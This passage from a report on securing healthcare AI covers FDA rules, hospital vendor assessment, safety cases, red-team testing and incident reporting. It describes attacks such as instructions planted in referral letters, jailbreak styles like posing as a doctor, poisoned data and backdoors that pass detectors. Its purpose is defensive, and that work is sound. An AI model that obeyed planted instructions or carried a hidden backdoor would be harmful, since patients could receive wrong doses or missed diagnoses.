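One argument that the rules are too weak is that they leave out many older products. The FDA has been authorising AI devices since 1995, but Section 524B applies only to submissions made since 29 March 2023. A clot reader that the FDA cleared in 2021 isn't covered until its maker needs a new submission. The section also doesn't cover products that need no submission. The Congressional Research Service reports that regulators had considered exempting several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. If they did, makers would no longer have a legal duty to file a patching plan for those products, and only the recommendations would remain.

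Oversight after sale is also weak. The US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify which extra powers it needs over AI devices. Congress has since ordered the FDA to assess its authority to monitor these devices in use.

Makers complain of duplication and delay. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations called the January 2025 draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. That complaint is fair for general software security, which the cybersecurity guidance covers at length. It is weaker for poisoning and adversarial inputs, because that guidance classes as low-risk some of the changes through which poisoned data could enter. Delay is also a serious concern, because if a new model finds clots that radiologists miss, patients can die while its maker prepares documents.

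To shorten the wait for generative AI devices, the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could work for common errors, which appear quickly once thousands of patients use a product. It suits security poorly, because an attack on one patient barely changes the averages that monitoring tracks. The FDA could accept more uncertainty about accuracy and still require security test results before sale.

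In the United States, regulatory review mostly doesn't delay security patches. Under 2016 guidance, the FDA generally doesn't need to review a change made only to strengthen security. Makers still have to test each patch, which takes time for a machine that keeps someone alive. The delay grows if a maker releases the patch together with a model change that does need review.

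## How hospitals and independent bodies check AI in use

Regulators review a product mostly before it goes on sale, and they don't see how a particular hospital connects the product to its records. The hospital has to check that connection itself, along with the tools that no regulator reviews, such as many note-writing products.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) gives detailed US instructions for these checks. The council is an industry body that advises the US government, and hospitals don't have to follow its guidance. More than 480 organisations belong to its cybersecurity group. According to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), 115 healthcare organisations joined the task group it set up in 2024 to write advice on AI.

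### From purchase to retirement

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the discharge assistant that reads a family doctor's letter and proposes drug changes. The table follows the steps in the council's guide.

| Step | Evidence the hospital asks for | Who checks it | Security question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | The problem to solve, alternatives without AI, a risk class | The department that wants the tool, then the head of IT or security | How much harm could a tampered tool do? |
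| Assess the vendor | Lists of components and outside models, penetration tests, defences against injection and poisoning | Security and compliance staff | Who else could change the model or its data? |
| Sign a contract | Terms on updates, audits, incidents and rollback | Lawyers and purchasing staff | Can the hospital refuse a suspicious update? |
| Test | A threat model, and results from a test copy of the hospital's systems | IT staff and the department | Does a planted instruction change what the tool does here? |
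| Switch on | Training records and a rehearsed incident plan | IT staff and the department | Can staff stop the tool and carry on? |
| Monitor | Accuracy, overrides, access logs, settings after each update | The department for accuracy, security staff for the logs | Has anything changed without approval? |
| Retire | Exported records, proof that the vendor destroyed its copies | IT and security staff | Does any old account or connection still work? |

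The risk class affects how thoroughly the hospital checks everything else. The council puts a tool in the medium class if clinicians make the final decision and normal checks catch its errors. It puts automated dosing recommendations in the high class and AI-controlled insulin pumps in the critical class. The discharge assistant fits both the medium and high classes, because it proposes doses and a doctor approves them. The high class is better for security, because an attacker may have changed the evidence the doctor would check.

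The Health Sector Coordinating Council warned in *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) that vendors leave some AI risks unreported, including leaks of training data. The council offers 69 questions for assessing a vendor. Many call for documents, but a vendor can answer some with little more than a statement that it has protections. A hospital learns more if it asks for the results of injection tests, the exact version tested and the number of attempts.

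Vendors often offer a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over several months. The report can show that the vendor promptly removes former employees' accounts, but it isn't evidence that the model is free of backdoors, because the auditor doesn't normally test the model's behaviour. The council warns hospitals not to rely only on standard questionnaires and certificates.

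Some AI reaches a hospital without going through purchasing, for example when a software update adds an AI feature to a scanner or an EHR supplier switches one on. The council suggests searching network traffic for connections to known AI services and comparing the hospital's equipment with the FDA's list of AI devices. Neither search would reliably find a feature that runs on the EHR supplier's own servers, since the traffic would look like ordinary EHR use, so the hospital has to ask the supplier about such features.

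### Contract terms and sign-off

The guide's examples of contract terms include 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches. The hospital could delay or reject an update, try it on a test system, and require the vendor to help restore the old version. After a breach that may have compromised the vendor's own systems, the hospital could demand an independent penetration test before reconnecting.

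One sample clause in the guide could weaken security. It makes security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, and lets each party share them only with employees and contractors who need to know. Another part of the guide protects reports to regulators, but a hospital that signed this clause unchanged might not be free to warn other hospitals about a flaw it found. The hospital should add an exception for sharing security findings with other hospitals.

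The council wants the hospital to list the ways an attacker could misuse the assistant, and then try them, before switching it on. For language models, the council recommends working through a list of ten common weaknesses from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security advice. Many weaknesses in AI appear only in how the model behaves, so examining the program's code isn't enough. Goh and colleagues add that hospitals should test on cases typical of the department and begin with a narrow, clearly defined task. The assistant could, for example, draft instructions for one ward before it proposes any drug changes.

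The guide's division of duties leaves a conflict of interest. The department that asks for the product is also accountable for confirming that it works as intended, and a department that has waited a year for a tool has a reason to accept weak results. The vendor is responsible for the threat model, although the hospital's security staff share accountability for it. Under Goh's proposal, security staff and a clinical committee must each approve a model before it goes live.

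When a hospital retires an AI system, the guide calls for the vendor to delete its databases, backups and logs, and for the hospital to keep the records it needs. The hospital has to export the logs before the vendor deletes them. Otherwise, if someone later discovers that the model was poisoned, nobody will be able to find the affected patients.

### Which practices are compulsory

The council's advice is too new to have a track record. The American Hospital Association (2026) promoted the April guide as practical, but its endorsement isn't evidence that hospitals following the guide suffer less harm. One of the guide's two lead authors works for Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals. In June, the council published a second guide, on governance, which covers data poisoning and adversarial attacks, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector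 Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The second guide also includes a scale hospitals can use to grade their own practice.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, training and the voluntary reporting of safety events. Hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation. The two organisations also announced plans for a voluntary certification.

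England has compulsory standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the makers and DCB0160 to the NHS organisations that use it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who oversees a hazard log and a written safety case. The standards predate generative AI, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on note-writing tools. It distinguishes tools that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to write summaries, which are likely to count as medical devices. It also tells organisations to complete the DCB0160 work before using either kind. Two months later, NHS England warned that clinicians were widely using note-writing tools that did not meet its requirements. A compulsory standard protects patients only if someone checks compliance before staff use a product, and a doctor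 can start using a web-based note-writing tool in minutes.

| Practice | Compulsory? | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guides | No | Published in 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No | Published in 2025 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes, in England | In national use for over a decade, with uneven compliance |
| NHS guidance on note-writing tools | Partly, through the standards it relies on | Many clinicians used tools that did not comply |
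| Company security audits such as SOC 2 | No, but buyers often demand them | In wide use, but not designed to test a model's behaviour |
| Assurance laboratories for health AI | No | Mostly proposals and small projects |

An assurance laboratory would test products for many hospitals at once. Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of these laboratories in *JAMA* in 2024. A laboratory could afford specialists that a small hospital could not, and a vendor might let it examine model weights that the vendor would refuse to share with hundreds of customers. Critics worry that laboratories run by large hospitals or technology companies would judge their own competitors. A laboratory's result applies only to the file it tested, so its report should include that file's hash.

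### A safety case and the assumption an attacker would break

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A short one for the model that looks for lung clots might read as follows.

- **Claim:** The model does not cause the hospital to miss clots.
- **Argument:** The model only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. A radiologist reads every scan, whatever score the model gives it.
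- **Evidence:** An audit of 1,000 scans found a radiologist's report for every one, and radiologists found as many clots per 1,000 scans as they did before the hospital bought the model.
- **Assumption:** The radiologist sees the image that the scanner produced.

An attacker who erases a clot from a scan in the image archive breaks the assumption that archived images are unaltered. The audit is still accurate and the radiologist still reads every scan, but the patient goes home untreated. Digital signatures from the scanner would support the assumption, but only if the scanner itself can be trusted. Because every check relies on some further assumption, the hospital can't prove them all. The safety case should therefore state which assumptions the hospital has accepted without proof and who would notice if one became false.

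Such gaps are easier to find in a written argument than in a list of completed checks. However, authors who are already sure that a system is safe may collect only evidence that supports their view. An official inquiry found this problem in the safety case for a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the safety case had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Someone outside the project should therefore try to break each assumption.

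Under the NHS standards, makers and hospitals rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. If a hazard log lists a forged scan as very unlikely because it has never happened, that rating is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

### Red-team tests and what a pass can show

In a red-team test, people try to make a system fail as an attacker would. Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot this way from the outside, but a vendor or hospital can give its testers more access.

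*A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, 2025) proposes a standard method for testing the security of medical AI. Testers would present a harmful question as educational, pretend to be a doctor, become more demanding over several messages, or try to extract patients' details. They would grade each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and count a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. They would report results separately for each specialty, because a wrong answer in emergency medicine can kill faster than one in dermatology.

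A grade of 3, a mixture of refusal and compliance, would count as a pass. This is risky in medicine because an answer could begin with a warning and still contain a lethal dose. None of the four attacks involves hiding an instruction in a letter or adding a false document to a retrieval collection. The paper is also a proposal without results. Its method is designed around GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can run on an ordinary computer, so a hospital could borrow the method but would learn little about its own product from GPT-2's score.

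A hospital also needs to know how many attacks the testers tried. Wang's team recommends the Wilson interval, a way of calculating the range of success rates that fits a result. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the upper end of the 95% interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

A product that blocked all 50 attacks in a test could still let through 7.1% of attacks, or about one in 14. If it blocked 500 out of 500, that figure would fall to 0.8%.

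Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the 50 attacks as a random sample of those the product will face. Testers choose attacks they know, while a real attacker looks for one the testers missed. Testing can prove that a product has a weakness, but a pass shows only that these testers did not find one in that version with the time and access they had.

Scans for backdoors have the same limit. In Tamang's test on everyday pictures, an auditor who relied on activation clustering would have passed a model with a working backdoor. Requiring two detectors to agree can make detection worse. In one run on chest X-rays, it reduced the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%, even though there were no false alarms to remove.

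### Whether the tests resemble real attacks

Some doctors object that red-team tests are unrealistic. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tried to mislead medical language models. They judged that only 11 used questions a clinician could plausibly ask at work, while 19 did not and three were mixed. Specialists took part in 19 studies, but only eight of those used plausible tests.

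In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was deceptive intent, such as telling a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. This group includes Clusmann's attack, which hid instructions in cancer images. Excluding such studies makes sense for predicting how a model will perform for honest doctors, but not for security, since a patient who wants opioids may well intend to deceive. Chang and colleagues accept that hospitals need to test for both honest and deceptive use.

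A better standard for a security test is whether a real attacker could deliver the input. An attacker could easily add a sentence to a referral letter, but could change the developer's system prompt only after breaking in or while working for the developer.

The review raises the more serious concern that nearly all the studies tested a model's response to single, separate questions. Such a test would miss an attack that carries over into later chats, as the one on Doctronic did. The review also left out studies of pure summarisation, so its findings may not apply to the discharge summaries and notes that hospitals increasingly ask AI to write.

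### Large and small hospitals

Surveys show that many hospitals test AI for accuracy. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had used such data to test for bias. ONC's figures for 2024 are higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Testing may have become more common, but the figures may not be comparable because Nong's team counted only tests on local data.

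The 2,425 hospitals are about half of the country's acute-care hospitals. If hospitals with more IT staff were more likely to answer, the true shares are lower. Neither set of results includes the share of hospitals with a plan for an AI incident.

Nong's team found that local testing was more common in hospitals that belonged to a health system, had high profit margins or built their own models. Small hospitals have too few staff to do much of this work. If a hospital asks all 69 of the council's questions about each of 30 AI products, it has 2,070 answers to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 345 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work for one person. The council therefore suggests a shorter set of basic questions for small and rural hospitals.

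Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A hospital with 50 confirmed lung clots a year could measure a model's 90% sensitivity only to within about eight percentage points either way. Several hospitals could combine their results or share the cost of one vendor assessment. Each would still need to test how the tool connects to its own records, because the tool's account may be able to edit drug lists at one hospital but not at another.

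Hospitals may get some federal help. Tamang describes an executive order of June 2026 that directs US agencies to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, explicitly including rural hospitals. It also directs officials to find out whether grants could pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities. The order doesn't mention data poisoning, and a tool that finds flaws in ordinary software won't detect a poisoned model.

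### Where an altered output gets recorded

Suppose the discharge assistant proposes three times the right dose because someone planted a false rule in a letter, and a pharmacist notices the wrong dose. The pharmacist will probably report it as a prescribing error by the doctor who approved it. If the vendor hears about it, its staff may call it a hallucination, the usual term for false information that a language model makes up. Both explanations are believable, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for an attacker. If the patient is unharmed, the pharmacist may correct the dose and report nothing.

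The council asks hospitals to classify each incident as a security breach, a model failure, a bias event or a data problem. Staff can't reliably tell which it is at the start, so a hospital could add "cause unknown" to the list and keep the logs until someone has ruled out tampering.

The FDA keeps a public database, MAUDE, of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and manufacturers must also report some malfunctions. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, examined 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25.2%). Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. Few reports are therefore likely to contain enough information to tell whether someone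 attacked the AI.

A forged scan might not lead to a report, because the maker could reasonably conclude that the model read the image correctly and so did not malfunction. The database's reporting rules don't cover tools that aren't medical devices, including many that write notes.

Health-ISAC, the threat-sharing network, is better suited to ordinary hacking than to attacks on AI. A hospital that finds malware can send other members the file's hash so they can search for the same file. They can't search for one false dose in one letter, although they might be able to search for the wording of a planted instruction. CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the US government and its partners, but sharing is voluntary, and a hospital that fears a lawsuit may not report an incident.

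General collections of AI incidents contain few attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% did not involve an attacker and about eight did. The incidents came from the news media, were not limited to medicine, and predate the widespread use of language models. A successful attack mistaken for an error would either be missing or be counted in the 95%. These limits make the figure a poor estimate of how often attacks happen, though it is still a good reason to prepare for accidents.

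### Whether normal performance is evidence against an attack

Most of what hospitals do after switching a tool on is performance monitoring. How much a month without alarms should reassure them depends on the attack. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after a quiet month = odds before × *P*(quiet, if attacked) / *P*(quiet, if not attacked).

Suppose the monitoring raises a false alarm in 5% of months without an attack and stays quiet in the other 95%. A crude attack that makes the model miss many more clots might set off an alarm 80% of the time. A quiet month then multiplies the odds of such an attack by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. An attack on one patient might raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 5.1%. A quiet month then multiplies the odds by 0.949 / 0.95, or about 0.999, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

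The council also recommends tracking how often clinicians override the tool. A sudden rise could expose clumsy tampering, because staff would reject strange suggestions, but the override rate would not reveal false suggestions that they accepted. Checking settings after each update is more useful for security, since the council warns that updates can reset them to their defaults. A reset could leave the assistant's accuracy the same while removing a limit on what it may change.

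Even when tampering lowers performance, the warning may go to the wrong people. Under the council's division of duties, the department that uses the tool is accountable for monitoring drift, and the head of security is only kept informed. A department that saw accuracy drop would naturally ask the vendor for a retrained model. If the vendor installs it before anyone has copied the old files, the hospital may lose the evidence of tampering.
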